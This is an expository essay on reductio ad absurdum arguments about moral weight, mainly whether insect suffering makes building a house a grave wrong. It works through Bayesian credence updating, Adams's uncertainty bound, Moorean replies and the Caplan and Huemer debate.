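# Reductio ad absurdum arguments about moral weight

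## Reductio arguments and moral weight

In a reductio ad absurdum, one argues against a claim by deriving an unacceptable consequence from it. Philosophers who ask which beings matter morally often use such arguments, especially about beings that are small and very numerous, such as insects, bacteria, and simple computer programs. If each of them matters even slightly, their numbers seem to turn ordinary human activities into moral disasters. Some people conclude that these beings cannot matter. Others accept that the activities are wrong, or look for a mistake elsewhere in the reasoning.

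Take the building of a house.

1. Insects can suffer.
2. Suffering counts morally, whoever has it.
3. Small harms add up, so that enough of them make a great harm.
4. Building a house kills huge numbers of insects.
5. So building a house is a grave wrong.
6. But it is absurd to call building a house a grave wrong.
7. So at least one of the premises is false.

In *Ethics and Insecticide*, the economist Bryan Caplan recounts using a reductio against ethical vegetarians. The target claim is the one the arguer sets out to refute, here that insect suffering matters. An auxiliary premise is any other claim the arguer needs to reach the absurd conclusion.

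The house argument needs more auxiliary premises than its numbered lines show. It moves from suffering to killing, but an insect under a bulldozer may die too fast to feel anything, so the arguer must add either that such deaths hurt or that they deprive the insects of good experiences. The argument also needs a decision rule, which is a principle for judging whether an act is permissible given the amount of harm it does. Few people would call it a grave wrong for a government to build a motorway, even though the government knows that people will die on it.

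### The moral terms

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which philosophers call valenced experiences. Whether insects have it is a scientific question, though a difficult one. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) starts from how little anyone knows about what consciousness does, whether it comes in degrees, which entities have it, and how to test for it.

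A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car, but on most views someone who kicks the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. Many philosophers once held that only rational agents had moral status. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes a general widening since then, with many now looking to sentience instead. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that many philosophers hold that some kind of consciousness is enough for moral status, others that it is necessary, and still others that it is neither.

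Moral weight is how much a being's interests count compared with those of a typical human. Two beings can both have moral status and differ in weight a thousandfold. One possible reason is that they differ in how well or badly their lives can go. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) defines a species' welfare range as the distance between the lowest and highest lifetime well-being that its members can realistically reach. Lohmar counts a species as "low-welfare" if its range is several orders of magnitude smaller than the human one. Insects live briefly, and their brains may allow only faint pleasures and pains, so even the greatest possible benefit or harm to an insect may be very small. Another view, which Lohmar connects with the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is that the same amount of well-being matters more in a creature with more developed psychological capacities.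 On this view, a person's pain could matter more than an insect's even if the two felt exactly the same pain.

Since nobody knows whether insects are sentient, people comparing them with humans often use expected moral weight, which is the probability that a being is sentient multiplied by its moral weight if it is. If insects have a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect has a millionth of a human's moral weight, then an insect's expected moral weight is 0.1 × 0.000001, or one ten-millionth of a human's.

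Aggregation means adding up interests across individuals, so that many small interests can outweigh a few large ones. If aggregation is unrestricted, the figures just given imply that a building site that kills ten million insects does as much expected harm as one that kills a person. The exact figures hardly matter, because any weight above zero leads to the same kind of conclusion if there are enough insects.

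### What sort of absurdity

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Nicholas Rescher sorts these arguments by whether they end in a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or an implausibility or anomaly. Logicians and mathematicians usually mean only the first kind. Rescher's example is division by zero. If x is not zero and x ÷ 0 is a definite quantity Q, then x = 0 × Q. But zero times anything is zero, so x = 0, which contradicts the supposition. The contradiction is enough to reject the supposition, without any appeal to facts about the world or judgments about what is reasonable.

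A reductio to a falsehood depends on facts about the world. "If that is true, then pigs can fly" works as a rebuttal because pigs cannot fly.

Rescher illustrates anomalies with a story about a will. A man leaves his sister any three of the valuables in his estate and his daughter the rest. The estate consists of a house, a bank account, a share in the family business and some costume jewellery. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace, the executor refuses, and she sues. Rescher supposes the judge would reject her reading of the will, since it would equally have let her take the house, the account and the business and leave the daughter only the jewellery. That outcome is absurd only because the father plainly did not want it, not because it involves a contradiction. A judge who had reason to think the father disliked his daughter would find nothing absurd in it.

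Arguments about moral weight are nearly always of this last sort. The sentence "building a house is a grave wrong" contains no contradiction, and no one can check it by looking, as one can with pigs. Most people simply find it incredible. The house argument therefore refutes its target only as firmly as people know that building a house is not a grave wrong. Probabilities can partly describe how firmly they know this, and what happens to the argument when its premises are uncertain too.

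Some reductio arguments, however, end in a contradiction, which cannot be accepted the way a strange conclusion can. In *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo considers the precautionary principle that if a harm might occur, we should assume for practical purposes that it will. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means this literally, but they point out that some possible harms exclude one another. A victim might die now, or might live and feel pain later. Taken literally, the principle would require us to assume both, which is inconsistent.

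### Why the logic does not pick a premise

Even a strict contradiction counts against a single claim only if everything else in the argument is secure. Rescher gives an example in which A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, and D is false. Adding A yields both D and not-D, so A is untenable, but only, as he puts it, in the context of the other givens. Someone who would rather keep A can deny that B implies C.

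The house argument has the same structure. Its claims, including the unstated ones, are that insects can suffer, their suffering counts, small harms add up, building a house harms vast numbers of insects, an act that does so much harm is a grave wrong, and building a house is not a grave wrong. These claims cannot all be true. Dropping any one of them removes the inconsistency, but logic alone does not determine which one to drop. Anyone who calls the argument a refutation of insect suffering has already judged the other claims more plausible.

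Two rules of inference make the choice easier to see. In modus ponens, we infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. In modus tollens, we infer not P from "if P then Q" and not Q. Let P stand for all the premises of the house argument together and Q for the claim that building a house is a grave wrong. An advocate for insects and a builder can both accept "if P then Q". The advocate accepts P and concludes Q, while the builder denies Q and concludes that P is false. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, observes that even the labels are interchangeable. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", so the builder can restate his argument as a modus ponens, which makes the advocate's a modus tollens.

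Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain familiar ethical principles, together with plausible science, would require humanity to give up most of the priority it now has. One is tempted to accept this conclusion, while the other is more inclined to change the principles.

Mathematicians also sometimes reject a premise because of its strange consequence and sometimes accept the consequence. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* reproduces two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients had a fraction as a solution, then x² = 2 would have one, and some whole number would be both even and odd. Mathematicians reject that premise. If every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind, then x² = −1 has one, which is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians accepted that premise and named the number *i*. A number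 that is both even and odd contradicts arithmetic, whereas one that is neither positive, negative nor zero contradicted only what people then believed about numbers. The claim that building a house is a grave wrong contradicts nothing as secure as arithmetic, but it is not obvious which example it resembles.

Williamson worries that a great many philosophical arguments are "pantomemes", his word for arguments that people can reasonably resist just by denying the conclusion. He thinks this is a serious problem for philosophy in general. It hurts onlookers who have no opinion yet, because they find a reasonable argument in each direction and no reason to prefer either.

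### The Moorean shift

A Moorean shift, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is the rejection of a premise because one is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premise is true. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know that there is a world outside the mind. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here another, and inferred that the external world exists. Williamson notes that there is dispute over whether Moore meant quite what later philosophers have made of this. Replying to a sceptical argument that he attributed to Bertrand Russell, Moore said it seemed to him more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than that any one of Russell's four assumptions was true.

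McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that this reply compares Moore's confidence about the pencil with his confidence in the assumptions, and that it does not locate the mistake. If Moore is more confident about the pencil, something must be wrong with Russell's argument, but he has not found out what. Anyone who uses the house argument against insects is in the same position. They have at best a reason to think that some premise is false, and they need a further reason to reject the one about insects.

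Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is obviously false has a mixed record. Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. Scarfone, in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, cites D. M. Armstrong's remark that we may still not have got to the bottom of Zeno's arguments, but nobody ought to accept their conclusion. McPherson imagines someone who first hears from physicists that a brick is mostly empty space and replies that the physics must be wrong because the brick is obviously solid. This reply fails, even though it has exactly the same form as the answer to Zeno.

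McPherson argues that Moorean replies are weaker in ethics than against scepticism about the external world. Giving up belief in the external world would overturn nearly everything a person believes, including science and the everyday ways people check their beliefs, whereas giving up a moral belief leaves most of that intact. Moral beliefs can also be explained in more ways that do not depend on their truth, such as by people's wish to think well of their own conduct. His main example is the view that nothing is right or wrong, which is far more sweeping than the claim that insects matter. But the comparison still applies in part to the house argument, because "building a house is not a grave wrong" is a moral judgement with far less support than "I have hands".

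Scarfone also thinks that common-sense moral claims may start out with a presumption in their favour, but need fresh support once somebody has made a case against them. He compares this to a trial, where the court presumes the defendant innocent, but the defence cannot answer strong evidence from the prosecution by repeating that presumption.

### The possible responses

One reply to the house argument is to deny that insects are sentient. The philosopher Michael Huemer, Caplan's opponent, held that insects probably feel no pain, so the argument fails. A firm denial would remove the argument's premise, but doubt about insect pain only lowers the insects' expected moral weight.

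Another response is to grant that insects suffer but deny that their suffering has much weight, or any. Their experiences might be faint, or the suffering of simpler minds might matter less. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that if humans have priority because of their sophisticated psychological capacities, then a future being with far more sophisticated capacities, perhaps an AI system, would seem to have priority over humans.

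One can also keep the weights and deny aggregation. Many people think that one should save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, but that enough cases of permanent paralysis could outweigh a life. Lohmar formulates a principle that would explain both judgements: no number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else if each of them is tiny by comparison. Applied to insects, the principle would mean that no number of them could outweigh a human life. Lohmar rejects it. He argues that if there were a species whose welfare range far exceeded ours, the principle would require us to save one of its members rather than any number of humans, which he finds clearly wrong.

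The decision rule is also open to challenge. Someone may agree that building a house does great harm in total and still think it permissible. Jonathan Birch, whose book *The Edge of Sentience* Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, proposes a duty to avoid causing *gratuitous* suffering. He does not count suffering as gratuitous if it occurs in a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it, so a builder who took reasonable care might satisfy the duty. Other disputes concern risk. A person who maximises expected value will accept a loss of 1 unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. They will not accept a loss of 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500, because the expected loss is only 5. A strictly precautionary rule might require accepting the loss in both cases. For beings that have only a small chance of being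 sentient, the two rules can lead to different decisions about the same building site.

Finally, one can bite the bullet and accept the counterintuitive conclusion instead of giving up a premise. In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Matthew Adelstein says that his case for insects starts from very modest premises: pain and suffering are bad, and one should try to prevent a lot of bad things and refrain from causing them. A reader who is surer of these premises than that building houses is morally acceptable has the same kind of reason to accept the conclusion as Moore had to reject Russell's.

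## How credence in the premises changes what a reductio shows

Moore answered Russell by comparing how sure he was of two things. Anyone who faces a reductio has to make a similar comparison, and can use probability theory to make it numerically. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so someone who is 90 percent confident that insect suffering matters has a credence of 0.9 in that claim.

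Bayesians, who study how credences ought to fit together and change, mostly accept two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. The first is that a person's credences in a set of possibilities must add up to 1 if the possibilities exclude each other and leave nothing out. The second is that when the person learns something new, they should drop their credence in every possibility incompatible with it to zero, and scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. If one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another before, it still is afterwards.

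### The odds rule

Let A be the target claim, "insect suffering matters", and B the absurd conclusion, "building a house is a grave wrong". Assume for now that the auxiliary premises are certain. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.01 in B, and regards the two as independent, so that supposing one true would not change their credence in the other. If an arguer then convinces them that A implies B, they must rule out the possibility that insect suffering matters but building a house is not a grave wrong.

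| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| A and not B | 0.891 | 0 |
| Not A and B | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Not A and not B | 0.099 | 0.908 |

The credences in the three remaining possibilities added up to 0.109, so the person divides each by 0.109 so that they sum to 1. The person's credence in A falls from 0.9 to about 0.08.

If they had instead started with a credence of 0.3 in B, their credence in "A and B" would have been 0.27, and their credences in the two possibilities without A would still have totaled 0.1. Learning the same thing would then have left them with a credence in A of 0.27 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.73. The argument and the initial confidence in A are the same as before, but this time the target claim remains more likely than not.

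The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on A are the credence in A divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Learning that A implies B removes the part of A in which B is false and leaves the possibilities without A in their old proportions. Hence:

new odds on A = old odds on A × P(B given A)

P(B given A) is the credence in B if we suppose A is true. In the examples, A and B are independent, so it equals the plain credence in B. Nine times 0.01 gives odds of 0.09, or a credence of 0.08, and nine times 0.3 gives odds of 2.7, or a credence of 0.73.

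The credence in B also changes, rising from 0.01 to about 0.09 in one case and from 0.3 to about 0.81 in the other. So the person who began at 0.3 used to think that building a house was probably not a grave wrong, and now thinks it probably is.

Two people who agree about nearly everything can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same argument. Suppose an advocate for insects has a credence of 0.99 in A and 0.05 in B, while a builder has 0.95 in A and 0.01 in B. Both are confident that insect suffering matters and that building a house is not a grave wrong. When they learn that A implies B, the advocate's credence in A drops to 0.83 and the builder's drops to 0.16. The results differ because the advocate was more confident that insect suffering matters than that building is permissible, while the builder was more confident that building is permissible.

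Neither could have kept both of their original opinions. The encyclopedia entry describes a betting argument for this. Suppose a person with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.99 in "not B" pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $99 for a ticket worth $100 if B is false. If A implies B, at most one ticket can win. The person has paid $189 and will get back at most $100, so at least one of the prices was too high.

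### Supposing the target claim true

The multiplier in the odds rule is the probability of the conclusion if the target claim is true. People can easily confuse this probability with how strange the conclusion sounds to someone who already assumes the target claim is false.

A dinner guest suspects that the mushrooms in the soup are death caps. The host replies that everyone at the table would then be in mortal danger, which is absurd. This reply has the form of a reductio but no force. Mortal danger seems far-fetched only if one already thinks the mushrooms are safe. If they are death caps, danger is expected, so P(B given A) is close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

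The same can happen with insects. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that insect suffering matters (A). Their credence that building a house is a grave wrong (B) is 0.8 if A is true and 0.001 if A is false. Their overall credence in B is about 0.08, so they find it incredible. But when they learn that A implies B, the odds of A are multiplied by 0.8, their credence in B given A, and their credence in A falls only from 0.10 to 0.08. If they had instead multiplied the odds by 0.08, their overall credence in B, their credence in A would have fallen below 0.01 and they would have thought they had refuted it.

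To judge the house argument properly, we therefore have to suppose that insects suffer and that their suffering matters, and then ask how surprising it would be if killing vast numbers of them were gravely wrong. Someone who thinks people's need for homes outweighs almost anything would still find that very surprising, so for them the reductio is strong.

### Learning that one thing implies another

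The odds rule also depends on how a person learns the implication. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain tomorrow and, if it rains, a 0.4 chance that the organiser of a football match will cancel it. The organiser then announces that she will cancel if it rains. Applied mechanically, the odds rule would lower the person's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.29, which is wrong because the organiser's policy has no bearing on the weather.

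The mistake is to leave out part of the evidence. Besides learning that it will not rain without a cancellation, the listener has learned the organiser's policy. She was just as likely to have that policy whether or not rain was coming, so the listener should become more confident of a cancellation and leave their credence in rain unchanged.

A low credence in B given A can have a similar source. If a person has good grounds for thinking that building a house is permissible, and would still have them whatever turned out to follow from insect suffering, then the implication counts against A. But they may never have considered what would follow if insects mattered. In that case, working it out may give them a reason to change their mind about building but not about insects.

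A further difficulty arises when people become more confident of a conditional without becoming certain of it. *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity* (Eva and Hartmann 2018) gives an example in which gold lies in exactly one of four regions (south-west, south-east, north-west or north-east), each equally likely. If the gold is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is one half. Someone then announces that the conditional "if it is in the west, it is in the south-west" has a probability of one half. This adds no new information, so it should not change anyone's beliefs.

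Logic textbooks, however, often treat "if P then Q" as equivalent to "not P, or Q". On that reading the conditional is true if the gold is anywhere but the north-west, so its initial probability is 0.75. Lowering it to 0.5 doubles the probability that the gold is in the north-west, from 0.25 to 0.5, for no reason. Eva and Hartmann instead treat the new information as a constraint on the probability of Q given P, and look for the credences that meet it while departing as little as possible from the old ones. They find that both methods give the same results about which forms of argument are reliable when people learn the conditional with certainty.

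An ideal Bayesian already knows every logical truth, so no reductio could teach them anything. If A logically implies B, they never gave any credence to "A and not B". Real people do learn from such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from 1915, when Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had gathered no new data. In a reductio, by contrast, somebody works out that a claim entails something they already thought false. The odds rule is best understood as a way for imperfect reasoners to repair credences that turn out to be incoherent.

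### Sharing the blame

The auxiliary premises in arguments about moral weight are never certain, although we have treated them as certain so far. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 that insects are sentient, 0.6 that a sentient insect has more than negligible moral weight, and 0.7 that small harms add up without limit. Suppose too that these credences are independent, that the three claims together imply the absurd conclusion, and that the person is certain the conclusion is false.

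They must then reject only the possibility that all three premises are true. That possibility had a credence of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.168, which leaves 0.832 for everything else. The possibility that the sentience premise is true and at least one other premise is false had a credence of 0.4 × (1 − 0.42), or 0.232. Dividing 0.232 by 0.832 gives a new credence in sentience of about 0.28, which is lower than 0.4 but not low enough to count as a refutation.

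A person who starts out confident of all the premises has to make larger changes.

| Premise | Doubtful person, before | Doubtful person, after | Confident person, before | Confident person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Aggregation | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The confident person had a credence of 0.81 that all three premises were true. Because this person is certain that the conclusion is false, all of that credence has to move to possibilities in which at least one premise is false. Credence in insect sentience falls most because it was the lowest of the three to begin with, which makes that premise the most likely to be false. Even so, the person still gives nearly even odds that insects are sentient.

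These results follow from a more general version of the odds rule. Let r be the credence that all the auxiliary premises are true, supposing the target claim is. Let b be the credence in the conclusion, before one notices the implication, supposing that all the premises are true. Learning that the premises together imply the conclusion multiplies the odds on the target claim by

1 − r × (1 − b)

If the auxiliary premises are certain, r is 1 and the multiplier is b, as in the original rule. If the conclusion is certainly false, b is 0 and the multiplier is 1 − r, the probability that some auxiliary premise is false. For the confident person, r is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Their credence in sentience ends at 0.47 if they are certain the conclusion is false, but at 0.63 if they allow a 0.1 chance that it is true.

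Each extra auxiliary premise that a person doubts lowers r, so the reductio reduces their credence in the target claim by less. Suppose the doubtful person also takes the decision rule into account, and gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that doing so much harm is a grave wrong. Then r falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and their credence in sentience drops only from 0.40 to 0.34.

An arguer who overlooks an auxiliary premise will therefore put too much of the blame on the target. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives an example from outside ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if the conditions for life arose by coincidence, the chance of this was below one in a billion billion, so even atheists should think it more likely that God made the universe suitable for life. William Flesch replied that the figure comes from current cosmology, which is far more likely to be mistaken than a one-in-a-billion-billion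 event is to happen. Parfit had assumed the cosmology was correct, so he put all the blame on the coincidence hypothesis.

All the figures in the table assume that the premises are independent, which may well not hold for people's real credences about insects. Someone might think that if insects are sentient at all, their experiences must be rich enough to have a good deal of weight. The probability of the other premises given sentience would then be higher than 0.42, and the reductio would lower the credence in sentience more than the table shows. Someone else might think that insects could be sentient only in a way too faint to matter, in which case that credence would fall less. With the same starting credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the final credence in sentience could be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on how the person connects the premises.

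### Adams's bound

A claim's uncertainty is defined as 1 minus its probability. In any valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, whether or not the premises are independent. This result is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

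*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) explains the result with a matchbox. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap stands for the probability that both are true, which is therefore at least 0.7. The uncertainties of the premises are 0.1 and 0.2, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3. Anything that follows from the pair is at least as probable as the pair. To add another premise, one treats the pair as a single claim and repeats the reasoning.

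Even if we take it as settled that building a house kills a vast number of insects, the house argument has four doubtful premises, concerning sentience, weight, aggregation and the decision rule. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1 about each, or 0.4 in total. To be consistent, they must give the conclusion a credence of at least 0.6, so they cannot dismiss it as absurd without becoming less confident in at least one premise.

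The bound also limits how confident a person can be in the premises if they find the conclusion absurd. Suppose their credence in the conclusion is only 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.95. Then the uncertainties of the four premises must add up to at least 0.95, but the bound doesn't determine how that doubt is divided. The person could have a credence of about 0.76 in each premise, or be certain of three and have a credence of 0.05 in the premise about sentience.

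A reductio may not require the doubtful person in the previous calculation to doubt the premises any further. Credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 have uncertainties that add up to 1.3, which is more than 1, so they are consistent with a conclusion that is certainly false. The person has something to revise only if they treat the premises as independent, and so give a credence of 0.168 to all of them being true.

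Long arguments are weak for the same reason. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the lower bound on the conclusion's probability is 0. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that when every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so a different proof from the same premises would not give a better guarantee. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, discuss a related effect in argument forms with three or more premises, including versions of modus tollens, where adding premises widens the range of probabilities the conclusion can have.

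Redundant premises reduce the effect of doubt about any one of them. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. Since a few of the reports are probably wrong, it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, but reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, because that conclusion does not depend on any particular report. The house argument has a little of this redundancy, because it needs only one of two premises: that the insects' deaths hurt, or that death deprives them of good experiences. In a refined version of the bound, each of two such alternatives counts at half its uncertainty. If sentience has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the alternatives 0.4 each, these premises contribute 0.5 to the total instead of 0.9.

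None of this applies to an invalid argument, as two examples from Edgington show. A person who is 90 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80 percent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the same credences are about who will beat whom at tennis, they put no limit on the credence that Mary will beat Sue, since Mary might beat John, John beat Sue, and Sue beat Mary. The house argument is like the tennis case if the arguer leaves out the decision rule, because a person could then be nearly certain of every stated premise and still give the conclusion any credence they liked.

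### Believing a premise and giving it some credence

People usually direct a reductio at someone who believes the target claim. But many people who worry about insects think only that insect suffering might matter, perhaps giving a credence of 0.05 to the claim that it does.

Such a person need not accept that building a house is a grave wrong, even if they are sure that this follows from the claim that insects matter. Edgington notes that when a valid argument has a single premise, consistency requires only that the conclusion be at least as probable as the premise. The person must therefore give a credence of at least 0.05 to the claim that building a house is a grave wrong. It is much less absurd to think there is a small chance that this claim is true than to believe it.

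A credence too low for belief can still give a person reason to act. Edgington imagines a patient whose disease has one known treatment, with a 40 percent success rate and no ill effects. The patient does not believe that the treatment will work, but has a good reason to take it. Sorting people into those who believe a claim, those who disbelieve it and those who do neither would miss this. It would also group someone who is 99 percent sure that there will be no storm at sea with someone who is 51 percent sure, although only the first is likely to take a boat out.

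A person with 5 percent credence in A has to accept whatever a 5 percent chance of A requires, which depends on the decision rule and the stakes. Suppose they maximise expected value. Clearing a building site in a different season would mean a loss of 1 unit and, if insects matter, would prevent 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units, so they should change the season. Giving up the house would mean a loss of 1,000 units and, if insects matter, would prevent 10,000 units of harm. The expected benefit is 500 units, so they may build. At 90 percent credence, the expected benefit would be 9,000 units, so they should give up the house. But if enough beings are affected, even a very low credence can again lead to extreme demands.

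Someone might find the milder requirement absurd too, and deny that a 5 percent chance of insect suffering should affect when anyone builds. This would be a new reductio with different premises. It would count against the credence of 0.05, the size of the stakes or the rule of maximising expected value, but not directly against the claim that insect suffering matters, because that claim is no longer a premise.

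The original reductio still counts against the target claim when credence in that claim is low. The odds rule applies at 0.05 as it does at 0.9, so if P(B given A) is 0.01, learning that A implies B cuts a credence of 0.05 to about 0.0005. But the absolute drop is smaller when the starting credence is low. Eva and Hartmann measure an argument's strength by how much it raises the probability of its conclusion, which for a reductio is that the target claim is false. By that measure, the reductio has a strength of 0.82 against someone who starts at 0.9 and less than 0.05 against someone who starts at 0.05, because the second person already thought the claim was probably false.

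### Arguments that run in either direction

Replacing belief with credence does not settle whether to accept an argument's conclusion or reject a premise. Williamson shows that modus ponens and modus tollens have matching probabilistic versions. If A certainly implies B, an advocate of A who gives it a probability of 0.9 must give B at least 0.9, while someone making the reductio who gives "not B" a probability of 0.9 must give "not A" at least 0.9. Each can still use the argument against the other, as they could when both were certain.

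*One Man's Modus Ponens* has an example about aggregation in which someone would pay $3 to clean the oil off one bird but nothing to save thousands of birds far away. People who trust multiplication infer from this inconsistency that the person should pay a great deal for the thousands. A commentator asked why one should not divide instead. If saving thousands is worth nothing to this person, then saving one is worth nothing either, and they should keep the $3.

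Williamson finds that several ways to break such a tie fail. A proof can establish that A implies B, but both sides already accept that. Intuitions differ between people, and someone with a reason to doubt the conclusion must also doubt the premises, however harmless they look. Evidence does not help if one side denies exactly what the other counts as evidence.

Eva and Hartmann's account is more encouraging, because it concerns what happens when people get new evidence. They say that "argumentation is learning", meaning that arguing gives people evidence for premises, which then changes their credence in the conclusion. They prove that if people learn "if A then B" with certainty and become more confident of A, their credence in B always rises. If they instead become more confident that B is false, their credence that A is false always rises. Invalid forms of argument don't guarantee such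 a rise. For example, a person who became more confident that building a house was a grave wrong, perhaps because the site was a rare wetland, could become either more or less confident that insects suffer.

On this account, the advocate and the builder both have a reliable argument, and repeating either one adds nothing. New evidence could bear on a premise or on the conclusion. An experiment on whether insects feel pain would be evidence about a premise, and it need not assume anything about building. A new reason to think that building is permissible would be evidence against the conclusion, if it did not assume that insects are unimportant.

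The guarantee weakens if people become more confident of the conditional without becoming certain of it. Suppose the house argument raises somebody's credence that building is wrong given that insects matter, but leaves their overall credence that building is wrong unchanged. Eva and Hartmann show that the person's credence in the target claim, that insects matter, can then go up. It is sure to go down only if the person takes the conditional in its reversed form, as raising the probability that insects do not matter given that building is permissible.

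People judge an argument partly by its logic and partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Eva and Hartmann discuss experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked students to accept only what followed necessarily from the premises. One argument was that no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. The students often accepted such arguments less readily than invalid ones with believable conclusions. These were mistakes about validity, but Eva and Hartmann argue that they make more sense if people treat the task as one about probability, since someone who doubts a conclusion has some reason to doubt what led to it. However, a person who reacts this way to the house argument may reject a valid step when the fault, if there is one,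 lies in a premise.

Williamson offers two partial remedies. One is to ask which side's premise is supported by what he calls normal informal standards of what is reasonable. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a person who knows only that a coin is fair should be 50 percent confident of heads. If such standards support only one side's premise, they shift the burden of proof, though they do not refute anyone. Which standards people share is an empirical question, and he suggests using questionnaires to answer it.

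The other remedy is to define a vague concept exactly and base the argument on that definition. For example, one can define a degree of belief as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. An opponent then has to offer a better definition. This remedy would be hard to apply to the house argument, because there is no agreed definition of moral weight or of a grave wrong.

Shared standards of reasonable belief may help more, and at first they seem to put the burden on the advocate. Most people would think it unreasonable to believe that every house-builder commits a grave wrong. Most would also think it reasonable to believe that suffering is bad, but the advocate needs much more than that, including the claim that tiny harms add up without limit, which is not widely accepted. Williamson adds, however, that a standard may be reliable only in typical circumstances, and that people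 should not rely on it in a case they know to be exceptional. Ordinary judgements about building developed among people who were thinking about neighbours, labourers and perhaps livestock. A site with ten million possible sufferers, each of almost no weight, may be too unusual for those judgements to be reliable.

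## Killing insects by driving and building

The house argument grew out of a long disagreement between two friends, Huemer and Caplan. Huemer is an ethical vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms because of what the animals suffer there. Caplan regards Huemer as the best of philosophers but thinks he is mistaken about this. In "Bugs", a post on the economics site Econlib (2016), Caplan observed that people kill insects whenever they walk, and pay for construction that kills more when they rent or buy a house, but that he had never heard even a strict vegan condemn this.

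### From conscience to counterexample

At first Caplan relied on the Argument from Conscience, which holds that if even scrupulous advocates of a view do not live by it, they probably do not believe it, and that if even they do not believe it, it is probably false. One of his examples was the animal rights group PETA, which holds that all animals have a right to live free from unnecessary suffering but wants people to decide case by case when they may kill insects. Caplan objected that nobody talks that way about humans. He argued that a driver who killed hundreds of people on a trip across the country could not excuse the deaths by saying he had to make the trip.

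The fact that vegans live in houses is weak evidence of what they believe, and weaker evidence of whether they are right. Someone who sincerely thought it wrong to kill insects would most likely still live in a house, because the alternative is so hard. Commenters under the post mentioned Jains who sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects, and one pointed out that a view may be very hard to live by. In *Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (Including Bugs)* (2016), Huemer added that by Caplan's test, defenders of slavery could have cited Thomas Jefferson in their favor, since he opposed slavery but owned slaves. Caplan replied that Jefferson's conduct did slightly undermine the case against slavery.

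Caplan soon made a better argument, which did not depend on anyone's sincerity. Huemer's case against factory farming rests on the principle that it is wrong to cause extreme suffering for minor benefits to oneself. In *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)* (2016), Caplan offered a counterexample in which a person must painfully kill one bug to build a house but could live in a tent instead. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 5* (2021), he changed the house to a swimming pool and the bug to a den of mice. He gave the strongest version, which uses ants, in *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1* (2025), where he also explains how he thinks such arguments work.

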